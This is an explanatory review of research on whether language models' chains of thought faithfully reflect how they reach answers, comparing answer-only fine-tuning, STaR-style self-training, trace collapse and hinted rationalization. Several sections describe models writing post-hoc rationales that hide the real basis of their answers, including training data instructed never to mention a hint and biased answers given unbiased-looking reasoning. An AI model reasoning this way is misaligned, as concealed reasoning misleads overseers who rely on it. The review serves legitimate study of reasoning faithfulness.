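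Overlap with human choices measures plausibility, so the researchers tested faithfulness separately by masking the named words and counting how often the label changed. For Llama-2-7B on the sentence pairs, training raised the rate from 1% to 33% for the named words and from 1% to 27% for randomly chosen words. Before training, the model had answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the pairs, and masking the whole input never changed its label, so most of the gain came from the model starting to use the input at all. On the biographies, which the models already classified well, the rate fell for all three models, from 37% to 16% for Llama-3-8B. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that further training taught the models to use extra cues in the unmasked words.

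### A direct route that already exists

The 5.6-point gain in Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that, on the trained tasks, answer-only training strengthens a direct route from question to answer. This matters for faithfulness only if the model also uses that route when it writes a chain of thought.

Models can form an answer before they start reasoning, even without special training on answers. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recorded the activations of instruction-tuned models at the last token before the reasoning began. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the model's final answer from those activations. On most tasks the probe scored above 0.9, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation of the answers gives 1. They also pushed the activations along the direction the probe had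 found. This often changed the final answer, and in most cases did so much more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. The early signal therefore influences the answer as well as predicting it.

Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer after answer-only training may therefore not have affected it before. Researchers have to measure the same model before and after training to tell whether the training was the cause. An early prediction of the answer also doesn't prove that the written steps are useless, because a model may lean towards an answer and still need the steps to settle on it.

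### Three models before and after fine-tuning

Lobo and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned separate copies on MedQA (US medical licensing exam questions), CosmosQA (commonsense understanding of short passages) and GSM8K, then tested every copy on all three datasets and on MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exam questions). They trained every model for two passes over its data, using QLoRA for Llama, a method that freezes a compressed copy of the model and trains small matrices added to it. They then ran their truncation, filler and paraphrase tests on every copy and recorded how often its answers matched those it gave with its original chains.

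After training on MedQA or CosmosQA, the Llama model generally scored as less faithful on all three tests. Its answers depended less on the later reasoning steps, and on average they changed more often when the steps were only reworded. The first two results fit the argument about a direct route. The paraphrase result fits it less well, because an answer fixed in advance should not change when the reasoning is reworded, and it suggests that the trained model's answers had also become less stable.

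Lobo and colleagues repeated the Llama experiments with added matrices of three sizes and again found less faithful reasoning on the medical and commonsense questions. Fine-tuning made little difference to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The published abstract reports that faithfulness fell on average across the four datasets, but the effect was mostly confined to the smallest model.

Lobo and colleagues think that larger models need smaller changes to their parameters to learn a new task. Another possible reason for GPT-4 is that its match rate had little room to rise, because it usually gave its final answer after a quarter of the steps even before fine-tuning. This explanation works less well for GPT-3.5, whose answers to GSM8K problems depended more on the steps.

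The test format may also have contributed. After cutting the chain of reasoning short, the researchers asked the model for its answer immediately, much as answer-only training does. A fine-tuned model might answer directly when interrupted, as it did in training, but still use its reasoning steps when it can finish them.

### Chains that repeat themselves

Some of the fine-tuned Llama models' reasoning had broken down. In one of Lobo and colleagues' examples, a man who wears contact lenses has pain and blurred vision in one eye, and the model must choose a diagnosis. The model fine-tuned on CosmosQA wrote ten steps, nearly all of which repeat that the patient has pain or blurry vision and that this "is a serious condition that needs to be addressed immediately". No step mentions a diagnosis, yet the model answered herpes zoster keratitis, a viral infection of the cornea.

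After fine-tuning, the model's steps had almost no content, and it is hard to see how they could have led to its answer. The original model's chain was fluent, but it was not a good record of how the model reached its answer either. It described a photograph of the eye that the model had not received and supported a diagnosis of herpes simplex keratitis, but the model then gave the same final answer as the fine-tuned one, herpes zoster.

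The other example is a word problem about a trader who buys bags of wheat for $20 each, pays $2 to transport each one and sells them for $30 each. His total profit is $400, so he sold 50 bags. The original model got this right. A fine-tuned copy left out the transport cost and calculated 40 bags, then divided total cost by sale price and got 29. It then wrote "He must have sold 29 bags" over and over.

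Repetitive chains make the faithfulness scores harder to interpret. If all ten steps repeat the same sentence, the first quarter contains as much information as the whole, so cutting the rest is unlikely to change the answer. The test correctly shows that the later steps didn't matter, but not whether the model ignored good reasoning or had none to use. All three models became less accurate on GSM8K with a chain of thought after fine-tuning, which also suggests that the quality of their reasoning had fallen. Lobo and colleagues do not separate the repetitive chains from the rest, so their results don't show how much faithfulness fell among well-formed chains.

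### Too many differences in one comparison

Lobo and colleagues trained Llama on worked solutions for GSM8K, but on bare answers for MedQA and CosmosQA. The GSM8K model wrote more faithful reasoning than the models trained on the other datasets. Reasoning steps in the training data may protect faithfulness, but this comparison doesn't establish that because the datasets also differed.

The study can't show that, because the subject changed along with the format. Lobo and colleagues think the subject caused the difference, because MedQA and CosmosQA require simpler reasoning and so led the model to overfit. The training settings differed too. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, was 20 times higher for MedQA than for GSM8K and twice as high for CosmosQA, and both datasets had more training questions than GSM8K. Any of these differences could have disturbed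 the model's reasoning more. A fair test would use the same questions and settings with and without the steps. The steps in GSM8K are also not self-generated, so even a clear result would not have shown how training on self-generated rationales compares.

### When a reasoning model stops reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought between an opening and a closing marker, then give a separate answer. Answer-only training can make the chain of thought disappear, an effect called trace collapse. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured this effect in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model for three passes over 2,674 chemistry questions and tested it every 100 updates on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and a set of programming tasks.

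A trace counted as valid if it was complete, contained some text and could be separated from the answer. "Complete" is a safer word than "valid", because the steps may still be wrong. The target responses left the reasoning block empty but gave an explanation before the answer. The data were therefore not strictly answer-only, and a model that leaves the block empty may still give an explanation after it.

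Rows without reasoning can take two forms. The developer can leave out the reasoning block or include an empty one. If o is the opening marker and c the closing marker, the loss for a response with an empty block is

−log p(o | x) − log p(c | x, o) − log p(y | x, o, c)

The middle term trains the model to close the block as soon as it has opened it. Suppose a reasoning model gives the closing marker a probability of one in a thousand there before training. The loss on that token is 6.9, and the correct token is the same in every row, so the model can learn it much faster than it can learn chemistry. If the row has no block, the response starts where the opening marker would normally be, so training moves probability from that marker to the first word of the response. Both kinds of row therefore train a reasoning model to skip its reasoning.

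The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deliberate use of this mechanism. Qwen3 was trained on a mix of examples with reasoning and examples with an empty reasoning block, with a flag in the prompt to indicate which was wanted. A developer can switch the reasoning off by inserting an empty block. Ordinary fine-tuning rows with empty blocks contain no such flag, so they probably teach the model to skip reasoning by default.

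The table gives Twist and colleagues' results before training and at the last test, in percent.

| Model | Training row | Complete traces, chemistry | Accuracy, chemistry | Complete traces, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy when the trace is complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 73.0 | 28.9 | 98.4 | 95.3 | 96.8 |
| | Empty block | 0.0 | 54.1 | 60.2 | 79.5 | 98.4 |
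| | No block | 0.0 | 52.3 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Before training | 57.4 | 32.4 | 93.8 | 85.9 | 89.2 |
| | Empty block | 70.9 | 43.2 | 100.0 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| | No block | 0.2 | 54.5 | 58.6 | 69.9 | 76.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Before training | 83.6 | 23.8 | 99.6 | 96.5 | 96.9 |
| | Empty block | 61.5 | 22.9 | 79.7 | 74.8 | 93.9 |
| | No block | 59.2 | 19.9 | 44.9 | 41.4 | 92.2 |
| Nemotron-7B | Before training | 73.0 | 34.0 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
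| | Empty block | 0.0 | 51.4 | 99.8 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| | No block | 0.0 | 53.5 | 99.4 | 92.4 | 92.5 |

On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing complete reasoning traces while their accuracy rose by 17 to 25 points, so a developer who checked only the answers would have thought the training had succeeded. With empty blocks, Qwen3-8B completed only about 10% of its chemistry traces after 400 updates and none after 700. No format was safe for every model. On GSM8K, empty blocks did more harm to Qwen3-8B, while leaving the block out did more harm to Llama-R1-8B and Olmo-3-7B.

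Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell after training with empty blocks, mostly because the model didn't finish some of the traces it started. The trace broke off in 18% of its responses, and the block was empty in 22%. If none of the broken-off responses counted as correct, about 93% of those with an empty block must have been right, so skipping the block did little damage to accuracy on those questions.

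Collapse has also occurred in applied work. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models no longer used their reasoning mode after fine-tuning to assign standard codes to German tumour diagnoses. The loss may have been an advantage for this task, because reasoning had not made the original models more accurate and took more than 100 times as long.

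In other cases accuracy falls too. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, fine-tuned a reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B on medical questions paired with answers that included no reasoning. Its accuracy dropped from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273.

### Keeping the reasoning

The loss on the empty reasoning block teaches the model to skip reasoning, so one remedy is to mask the block along with the prompt. When Twist and colleagues did this, Qwen3-8B completed 83% of its chemistry traces instead of none, and its GSM8K accuracy stayed at 96.5%. However, it learned less chemistry, reaching 45.1% instead of 54.1%. Masking worked less well for Llama-R1-8B, which completed 54% of its chemistry traces.

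They also tried filling the block with short summaries of the reasoning, which GPT-5-mini wrote from each question and its correct response. With these summaries in the training data, Qwen3-8B and Llama-R1-8B completed at least 98% of their chemistry traces. The same data had the opposite effect on Olmo-3-7B, which completed only 22% of its GSM8K traces. Most of the rest stopped well below the length limit. Twist and colleagues suspect a conflict with Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning, but they didn't test this.

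Shenfeld and colleagues used the model as its own teacher. One copy is given an example response in its prompt, and a second copy is trained to match the first copy's predictions on text the second copy generates. Because the first copy still reasons at length, the training target includes reasoning even though the dataset doesn't. Trained this way, Olmo-3-7B reached 43.7% on the medical questions and kept most of its response length, but the training took about 2.5 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

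These remedies all keep text in the reasoning block, but none tests whether the answer depends on that text. A summary that GPT-5-mini wrote after seeing the answer does not record how the smaller model would have reached that answer.

### Missing, worse or unfaithful

A drop in accuracy after answer-only training may mean that the model reasons less often or that it reasons less well. Twist and colleagues' last measure, accuracy among responses with a complete trace, helps to distinguish these. Olmo-3-7B with no block lost accuracy mostly because it reasoned less often. Its GSM8K accuracy fell by 55 points, but when it finished a trace it was still right 92% of the time. Llama-R1-8B with empty blocks completed every GSM8K trace, but its accuracy still fell from 86% to 70%, so either its reasoning or its use of that reasoning had become worse.

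This measure can make a model look better than it is, because the traces that survive may come from easier questions. As a further check, Twist and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge complete GSM8K traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 from before training and 100 from after. It rated 94% of the traces from before training correct and 92% of those from after.

A model that has stopped reasoning can also be made to reason. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct solutions to maths problems. One copy saw 4,480 solutions once each, and another saw 579 of them about eight times each. Both then solved about 95% of a set of competition problems. Sheikh next trained both briefly on everyday instructions, with no reasoning in the data. Afterwards, neither copy opened a reasoning block unprompted, and each solved about a third of the problems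 or fewer. When Sheikh opened the block for the model, so that it had to start reasoning before it could answer, the copy that had seen each solution once solved 94.7% of the problems, so it had kept the ability to reason.

The copy trained on repeated solutions reached only 59.3% with the block open. Sheikh then trained both copies on bare answers to unrelated programming puzzles for just 20 updates, at three times the earlier learning rate. The copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 22.5%, with a median response of 103 tokens, while the copy that had seen each solution once stayed at 94.8%, with a median of 1,294 tokens. The same answer-only data can therefore be almost harmless or very damaging, depending on the model's earlier training.

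Another 20 updates reversed most of even the severe damage, closing 97% of the gap between the two copies. The examples in those updates showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics, so the answer-only stage had suppressed the model's ability to reason without erasing it.

Detecting unfaithful reasoning takes an intervention such as Lobo and colleagues' edits to the steps, because measuring completeness or accuracy can't reveal it. But their tests included chains that had broken down and questions that the model could perhaps answer directly. Their results are reasonable evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model's answers came to depend less on its written steps, but weaker evidence that the model had stopped using reasoning that was still good.

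## Training on rationales the model wrote itself

Training on self-generated rationales, unlike fine-tuning on bare answers, trains a model to write out its reasoning, and the correctness filter determines which rationales are used. The best-known version is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), the training loop that Zelikman and colleagues built around this filter. Most later methods change one or two parts of the loop.

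### How STaR works

STaR needs a pretrained model, a set of questions with correct answers, and a few worked examples. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. For CommonsenseQA, a dataset of five-choice questions about everyday life, they needed only ten worked examples. Each round has five steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples and a training question, then writes a rationale and an answer. It makes one attempt, always choosing the most probable next token.
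2. The correctness filter discards the attempt if the answer is wrong.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the developer marks the correct answer in the prompt and the model tries again. This is hinted rationalization. If the new attempt ends in the correct answer, it joins the training set without the hint.
4. The developer trains the original pretrained model on all the rationales that passed.
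5. The newly trained model writes the rationales for the next round. The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

Returning to the original model in step 4 limits overfitting. Without step 3, the loop would stall because a question the model never gets right would never produce a training row. In one hinted prompt, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the option "grocery cart" is labeled "CORRECT". The model then generates a rationale that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout and that a cart makes the most sense. Training rows made this way omit the label, so the rationale looks like an argument that led to the answer.

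### Why the filter resembles reinforcement learning

Zelikman and colleagues treat the rationale r as a latent variable, meaning an unobserved step between the question x and the answer y:

p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) p(y | x, r)

A model's probability of giving the correct answer is an average over every rationale it might write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. Suppose a model writes the right derivation for Ana and Ben's cards 60% of the time and then answers 7 with probability 0.99. Otherwise it writes something else and answers 7 with probability 0.1. Its overall chance of answering 7 is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.1, or about 0.63.

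Nobody can add up every possible rationale, but sampling gives an estimate of how to change the parameters to raise this probability. If ŷ is the sampled answer, the gradient is

∇p(y | x) = E[ 1(ŷ = y) ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x) ]

Here E is the average over samples from the model, and 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula multiplies wrong attempts by zero, which has the same effect as the filter discarding them. For correct attempts, it leaves the gradient that makes the sampled text more probable, which is ordinary fine-tuning on that text. STaR therefore approximates a policy gradient, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The match is not exact because STaR uses the single most probable attempt instead of random samples and takes many training steps on the same batch.

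The formula also implies that if the model is equally likely to answer correctly whatever it writes, the exact gradient has no effect, on average, on which rationales it writes. A rationale becomes more common only if it makes a correct answer more likely than other rationales do. This favours useful reasoning somewhat, but STaR's shortcuts weaken the effect. Repeated training on one attempt per question teaches the model to reproduce that attempt whether or not the rationale helped. A rationale can also make a correct answer more likely without deriving it, for instance by stating the answer in its first line.

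### Accuracy in the original experiments

The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in percent, with the share of the training questions that each method used.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | Questions used | GSM8K | Questions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with example answers, no training | 20.9 | about 0 | 3.0 | about 0 |
| Prompt with example rationales, no training | 36.6 | about 0 | 3.1 | about 0 |
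| Answer-only fine-tuning | 60.0 | 100 | 5.8 | 100 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 69.7 | 10.1 | 25.0 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 86.7 | 10.7 | 28.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR scored 12.5 points higher than answer-only training and came close to the 73.0% scored by GPT-3, a model 30 times larger that was trained on answers alone. On sums of up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written steps. Hints sped up early progress, with accuracy on two-digit sums rising from under 1% to 32% after one round.

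These scores are now of historical interest, since Qwen3-8B solved 95% of Twist and colleagues' GSM8K sample before any fine-tuning. The margin over answer-only training still matters because later arguments about faithfulness depend on it. But it is less robust than it appears in the table, because the STaR results for CommonsenseQA come from models that were also given the worked examples during fine-tuning. Without those examples, STaR reached 69.9% with hints but only 60.9% without hints, barely above answer-only training.

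### What later methods changed

Zelikman and colleagues took one attempt per question because random sampling more often led to correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and in arithmetic the written steps became nonsense. Later methods still sample many attempts per question, usually with stronger models. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) applied one such method, rejection sampling fine-tuning, to GSM8K in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. The model first trains on human-written solutions and then writes 100 attempts per question. The developer discards attempts with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation and keeps one attempt for each distinct list of equations. The pretrained model then trains on the human-written and self-generated solutions together.

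LLaMA-7B averaged 53 correct attempts per question, but only about five were distinct. Training on them raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing, apparently because its attempts were too similar, with fewer than three distinct ones per question. The baseline was training on human-written rationales, so the gain is not evidence about answer-only training.

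*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop as expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between filling in hidden variables and refitting the model. Sampling and filtering fill in the rationales, and fine-tuning refits the model. Singh and colleagues left out hinted rationalization because, in preliminary tests, it substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

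STaR also gives little weight to hard questions. Its objective is the probability of the correct answer, p(y | x), whose gradient equals p(y | x) times the gradient of log p(y | x). Compared with optimising the logarithm, this reduces the weight of a question the model gets right 2% of the time by a factor of 45 relative to one it gets right 90% of the time. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) optimises the logarithm instead. Its method, TRICE, stores one correct rationale per question and replaces it whenever a new attempt succeeds, so a hard question still contributes to training when the latest attempt fails. TRICE can also use incorrect attempts, by making them less probable. By the end of training, it had found a correct rationale for about 99% of GSM8K training questions, against 80% for STaR.

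Other methods check more than the final answer. *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) presents CREST, which samples 16 rationales for each multiple-choice question. For every option, the model reads the rationale and judges whether that option is correct. CREST drops rationales that lead to too many wrong judgements, then trains the model further to prefer rationales that do well. With Llama 3 8B, the filter alone raised accuracy over rejection sampling by about one point on two datasets and nearly two on another, even though it left fewer rationales to train on. The filter tests whether a rationale leads a reader to the right conclusions, which is closer to validity than to faithfulness, so a coherent argument written after the model had settled on its answer would pass easily.

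*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) removes the answer key. The model writes short thoughts at points throughout ordinary web text, and each thought is rewarded according to how much better the model predicts the following words with it than with several alternative thoughts, on average. A thought that doesn't change the predictions earns no more than alternatives that don't change them either. The correctness filter makes no such comparison and gives full credit to any rationale that precedes a correct answer.

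### What the correctness filter keeps

Suppose a model attempts 100 five-choice questions. It solves 60 by reasoning and guesses the other 40, each time writing a rationale that has no effect on the guess. A fifth of the guesses are right, so 8 pass the filter. The training set then has 68 rationales, and 8 of them (12%) had no effect on the answer. If hinted rationalization adds rationales for the other 32 questions, the set grows to 100, and 40 of those rationales did not come from reasoning forward to an answer.

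The number of lucky guesses depends on the task. With two options per question, 20 of the 40 guesses would pass and make up a quarter of the unhinted set, while almost none would pass if the questions had open numerical answers. Zelikman and colleagues note that simple heuristics, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, reach about 30% accuracy on CommonsenseQA. At that rate, 12 of the 40 would pass. They describe filtering out bad reasoning on tasks with few options as an open problem.

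The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what GPT-J trained on. It began at 36.6% on CommonsenseQA, about what a model would score by solving 21% of the questions and guessing the rest. About 43% of the rationales it kept in the first round would then be lucky guesses. In the final model's training set, unhinted rationales covered 78.2% of the questions, and the same calculation puts lucky guesses at about 7% of those rationales. Hinted rationales covered another 8.5% of the questions and made up about a tenth of the set, so the 32 in the example is high for the original experiment.

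The later figure is probably too optimistic, because by then the model had trained on many of the same questions and could have remembered the answers. Phan and colleagues found such memorisation when they ran STaR on small datasets. On 19 of 27 tasks, the final training loss for a whole rationale was below 0.01, which means the model would reproduce it word for word about 99% of the time. A model that has memorised both the rationale and the answer to a question no longer needs to derive the answer from the rationale.

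Some of the rationales that pass clearly played no part in producing the answer. In one of Zelikman and colleagues' examples, a squirrel runs home and the question is where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model wrote that "Squirrels are not small dogs" and concluded that the answer is a tree. Nothing in the rationale favours the tree, so the model must have got the answer some other way. Numerical answers do not prevent this entirely. When the model's solution to a GSM8K problem was much shorter than the reference solution, the model had usually made mistakes and reached the right number by accident.

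Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tried to count solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote about 60,000 solutions to GSM8K training problems, and 46,836 had the correct answer. Software then checked the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed without explanation and rejected impossible values such as negative numbers of people. About 34% of the correct-answer solutions failed these checks. Over five rounds of training, keeping every solution with a correct answer raised accuracy from 80.5% to a peak of 86.6%, after which it fell slightly. Keeping only those that also passed the checks raised accuracy to 91.0%. With no filter, accuracy fell to 73.2%.

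The 34% may overestimate how much of the reasoning was bad. Reasoning models often make a mistake and correct it later, and a program that counts wrong equations can reject a solution even if the mistake was corrected. However, a manual audit of 100 rejected solutions put the rate of wrongful rejections below 4%. Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from learning to write shorter responses. Zhang capped responses at 2,048 tokens, and the model initially scored only 45.5% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Another Qwen3 model of the same size scores 96.0% on that test with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

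These checks test whether a rationale is valid. Of the three rationales for Ana and Ben's cards that ended in 7, an arithmetic check would reject the one containing "5 + 3 = 7" and pass the other two. One of those is the textbook derivation written after the answer was fixed. The other appeals to how such puzzles usually turn out and contains no equation to check.

Filtering for correct answers also changes which questions remain, and this may matter as much as lucky guesses. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares training on 1,000 reasoning traces with training on the 421 that had correct answers. The full set produced the better model, although it was also more than twice as large. Filtering had mostly removed long, exploratory traces on hard problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,000 tokens to 8,000. Lanham and colleagues' tests showed that easy questions are the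 ones a model can most often answer without written steps. A correctness filter therefore tends to keep the questions where the model least needs the rationale to reach the answer.

### Rationales written with the answer in view

Hinted rationalization returns hard questions to the training set, but the model now writes each rationale r after seeing the answer y as well as the question x. This means rationales are sampled from p(r | x, y) instead of p(r | x). Zelikman and colleagues suggest that this may be a better distribution to search for good reasoning. A model could use the answer to find a sound derivation, as students do with the answers at the back of a textbook, but it could also write anything and append the answer.

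In experiments for both STaR and TRICE, a model copied the answer it was given instead of reasoning toward it. In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues included hints during training, and the model learned that the final answer always matched the hint. Given a question about where Billy waited for his wife to arrive from France, it argued for the airport and then answered "train station", the hinted option. In TRICE, Phan and colleagues tried training a separate guide model to write rationales from the question and answer. In one run, it wrote almost the same text as a model that wasn't given the answer, then inserted the correct answer at the end. The divergence between the two models' predictions was about 0.6 before the final-answer section and 42.5 within it.

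In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write solutions to the same 935 maths problems twice, once from the problem alone (unhinted) and once with the answer and a request for reasoning that arrives at it (hinted). All the solutions passed the same correctness filter. The model scored 95.1% on MATH-500 after training on the unhinted solutions, almost exactly its original score, and 78.9% after training on the hinted ones. The gap reached 27 points on harder olympiad problems. Shortening the unhinted solutions to match the length of the hinted ones made almost no difference, so length did not cause the gap.

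Most of the accuracy loss came from asking the model to justify a given answer. When the answer was visible but the instructions were neutral, the loss was about one point. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of the hinted solutions, compared with 27% of the unhinted ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues deleted only the line where the answer first appeared from the hinted solutions that stated it this early, which recovered 83% of the accuracy lost by training on those solutions.

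Even on new problems with no answer provided, the model trained on hinted solutions stated its eventual answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 49% of the time, compared with 37% for the model trained on unhinted solutions. This is consistent with hinted training encouraging the model to commit to an answer early and justify it afterwards. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiment measured where the answer appeared, not whether later steps affected it. The difference also shrank when the answer's position was measured in characters instead of as a fraction of the reasoning, since the model trained on hinted solutions wrote longer chains.

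These findings do not contradict STaR's gains from hints. Training on a STaR-style dataset, with hints only for failed questions, lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 4.0 points, but on multiple-choice tests even training with hints for every question did no measurable harm. CommonsenseQA, which STaR used, is multiple choice. STaR's model, GPT-J, also had far more to gain from extra questions than a model that already scores 95%.

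Hinted rationales pose a more basic problem for disclosure, because the hint is the main influence on the answer and the method requires the text to leave it out. *SkillFactory* (2025) tells the model "You will never mention the hint at all" and then removes any response containing the word "hint". This makes sense for developers, since the hint won't be there when the model is in use, but every such training example shows reasoning that conceals where its answer came from. Accuracy scores cannot show whether a model trained on these examples also becomes less likely to mention a cue in a user's prompt.

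The answer can still influence a model's reasoning after mentions of it are removed. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that telling a model to avoid the answer reduced the words its reasoning shared with the answer but strengthened the answer's effect on how the reasoning developed. The model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. They instead had the model write an abstract outline first and then fill it in, which reduced both the shared words and the answer's effect.

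Filtering can also change how certain the reasoning sounds. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a model was trained on rationales that a teacher model had written with hints, some of which openly mentioned the correct diagnosis. The trained model corrected itself an average of 0.83 times per response. A version trained with those mentions removed corrected itself only 0.15 times, less often than the teacher, which averaged 0.28. Readers could easily mistake the lack of self-correction for more confident reasoning.

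### What a gain in accuracy establishes

In an appendix on bias and faithfulness, Zelikman and colleagues note that STaR amplifies whatever reasoning leads to correct answers on its dataset. If a stereotype helps to predict the answer key, training will strengthen it, and hinted rationalization makes this worse by drawing out biased answers that the model would not have reached alone. Their one encouraging observation was that the rationales seemed to disregard gender when it was irrelevant. Asked where a woman should store her sunglasses, for example, the model wrote that sunglasses are stored in purses and answered "purse".

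That example is weak evidence because the word "woman" may well have made "purse" more likely, and the rationale would look the same if it had. Changing "woman" to "man" would be a better test. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a model could choose answers in a biased way and write unbiased rationales for them.

"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" responds to the wider worry about faithfulness by noting that STaR beats answer-only training. It argues that this result, together with earlier experiments on chain-of-thought prompting, makes it clear that writing a rationale first improves the answers. If so, the rationale has at least some effect on the answer.

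The argument is sound when the same model is tested with and without rationales. If a model scores 72.5% when it writes a rationale and 60.0% when it answers directly, then writing the rationale changed a wrong answer into a right one on at least 12.5 of every 100 questions, or 17% of its correct answers. The model might have answered the other 83% correctly without a rationale. The argument therefore gives a minimum for how many rationales mattered across the whole test, but it does not show which ones.

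However, STaR's two scores come from models trained differently, so the gap between them includes the effects of repeated rounds, different training text and the worked examples. The worked examples accounted for 7.9 points in the version without hints. Training on rationales could also improve a model in ways that persist when it answers directly. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which the model answers first and justifies its answer afterwards, so the justification cannot have helped to produce the answer. It suggests that some of the gains people attribute to reasoning come from how the prompt conditions the model.

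Training on self-generated rationales does not always beat answer-only training either. The table gives accuracy in percent for the studies that include both. The last column is TRICE for PaLM 2-M and CREST for Llama 3 and Gemma.

| Model | Task | Answer-only | STaR | Later method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Addition | 76.3 | 89.5 | |
| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | 60.0 | 72.5 | |
| GPT-J | GSM8K | 5.8 | 10.7 | |
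| PaLM 2-M | GSM8K | 19.4 | 53.5 | 74.7 |
| PaLM 2-M | BIG-Bench Hard (27 varied tasks) | 70.4 | 62.0 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | CommonsenseQA | 80.2 | 76.2 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 80.8 | 78.0 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | ReClor (logic from admissions tests) | 77.4 | 58.6 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 7B | CommonsenseQA | 84.4 | 77.6 | 80.7 |
| Gemma 7B | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.6 | 82.3 | 84.5 |
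| Gemma 7B | ReClor (logic from admissions tests) | 81.9 | 58.4 | 70.0 |

With Llama 3 and Gemma, answer-only training beat STaR on every dataset, including the one STaR became known for. It also beat CREST in four of the six comparisons. Part of the lead of answer-only training on ReClor may come from shortcuts, because some ReClor questions contain biases that give away the answer. Phan and colleagues trained only a set of vectors placed before the question, with as few as 150 examples for some tasks. They suspect that STaR overfitted to its small number of rationales on BIG-Bench Hard.

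Accuracy can fall even when a model relies completely on its rationales, because it may follow its own poor reasoning to a wrong answer. This could explain STaR's low scores on ReClor. Similarly, a gain in accuracy does not show that every rationale affected the model's answer.

The evidence that models rely on their written reasoning is strongest for calculation. PaLM 2-M's 34-point lead on GSM8K is hard to explain unless the written steps helped, even allowing for the differences in training. In GPT-J's addition problems, a mistake in the written steps was extremely likely to produce a wrong sum. On CommonsenseQA, the model could often answer correctly without a useful rationale, so a similar gain in accuracy is weaker evidence of how it used the text. None of these gains shows whether the text discloses a stereotype or hint that shaped it.

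## Experiments that compare the two kinds of training

To compare how answer-only fine-tuning and training on self-generated rationales affect faithfulness, researchers need to train the same model both ways and then interfere with its reasoning. Only one study seems to have done this, and its results are mixed. The others compare answer-only training with another kind of reasoning or explanation, or test self-training without an answer-only version for comparison.

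### Both kinds of training under one test

In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to make chains of thought more faithful, using answer-only fine-tuning as a baseline. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B on AQuA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For one of the other versions, the model wrote one chain of thought for each training question, and the researchers kept the chains that ended in the correct answer, which amounts to one round of STaR without hints.

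Their test is a form of truncation that uses probabilities. They show the model its steps one at a time, record the probability of its final answer after each, and use the area above the curve as the score. Suppose the answer to Ana and Ben's problem has a probability of 0.2 before any steps, 0.4 after the first and 1 after the second. The score is 0.5. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the score would be 0.05, because the steps raised the probability only slightly.

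The table gives the scores for GPT-3.5, with accuracy in percent.

| Training data | AQuA score | AQuA accuracy | LogiQA score | LogiQA accuracy | TruthfulQA score | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 60 | 0.40 | 47 | 0.30 | 64 |
| Correct answers only | 0.65 | 60 | 0.38 | 38 | 0.35 | 83 |
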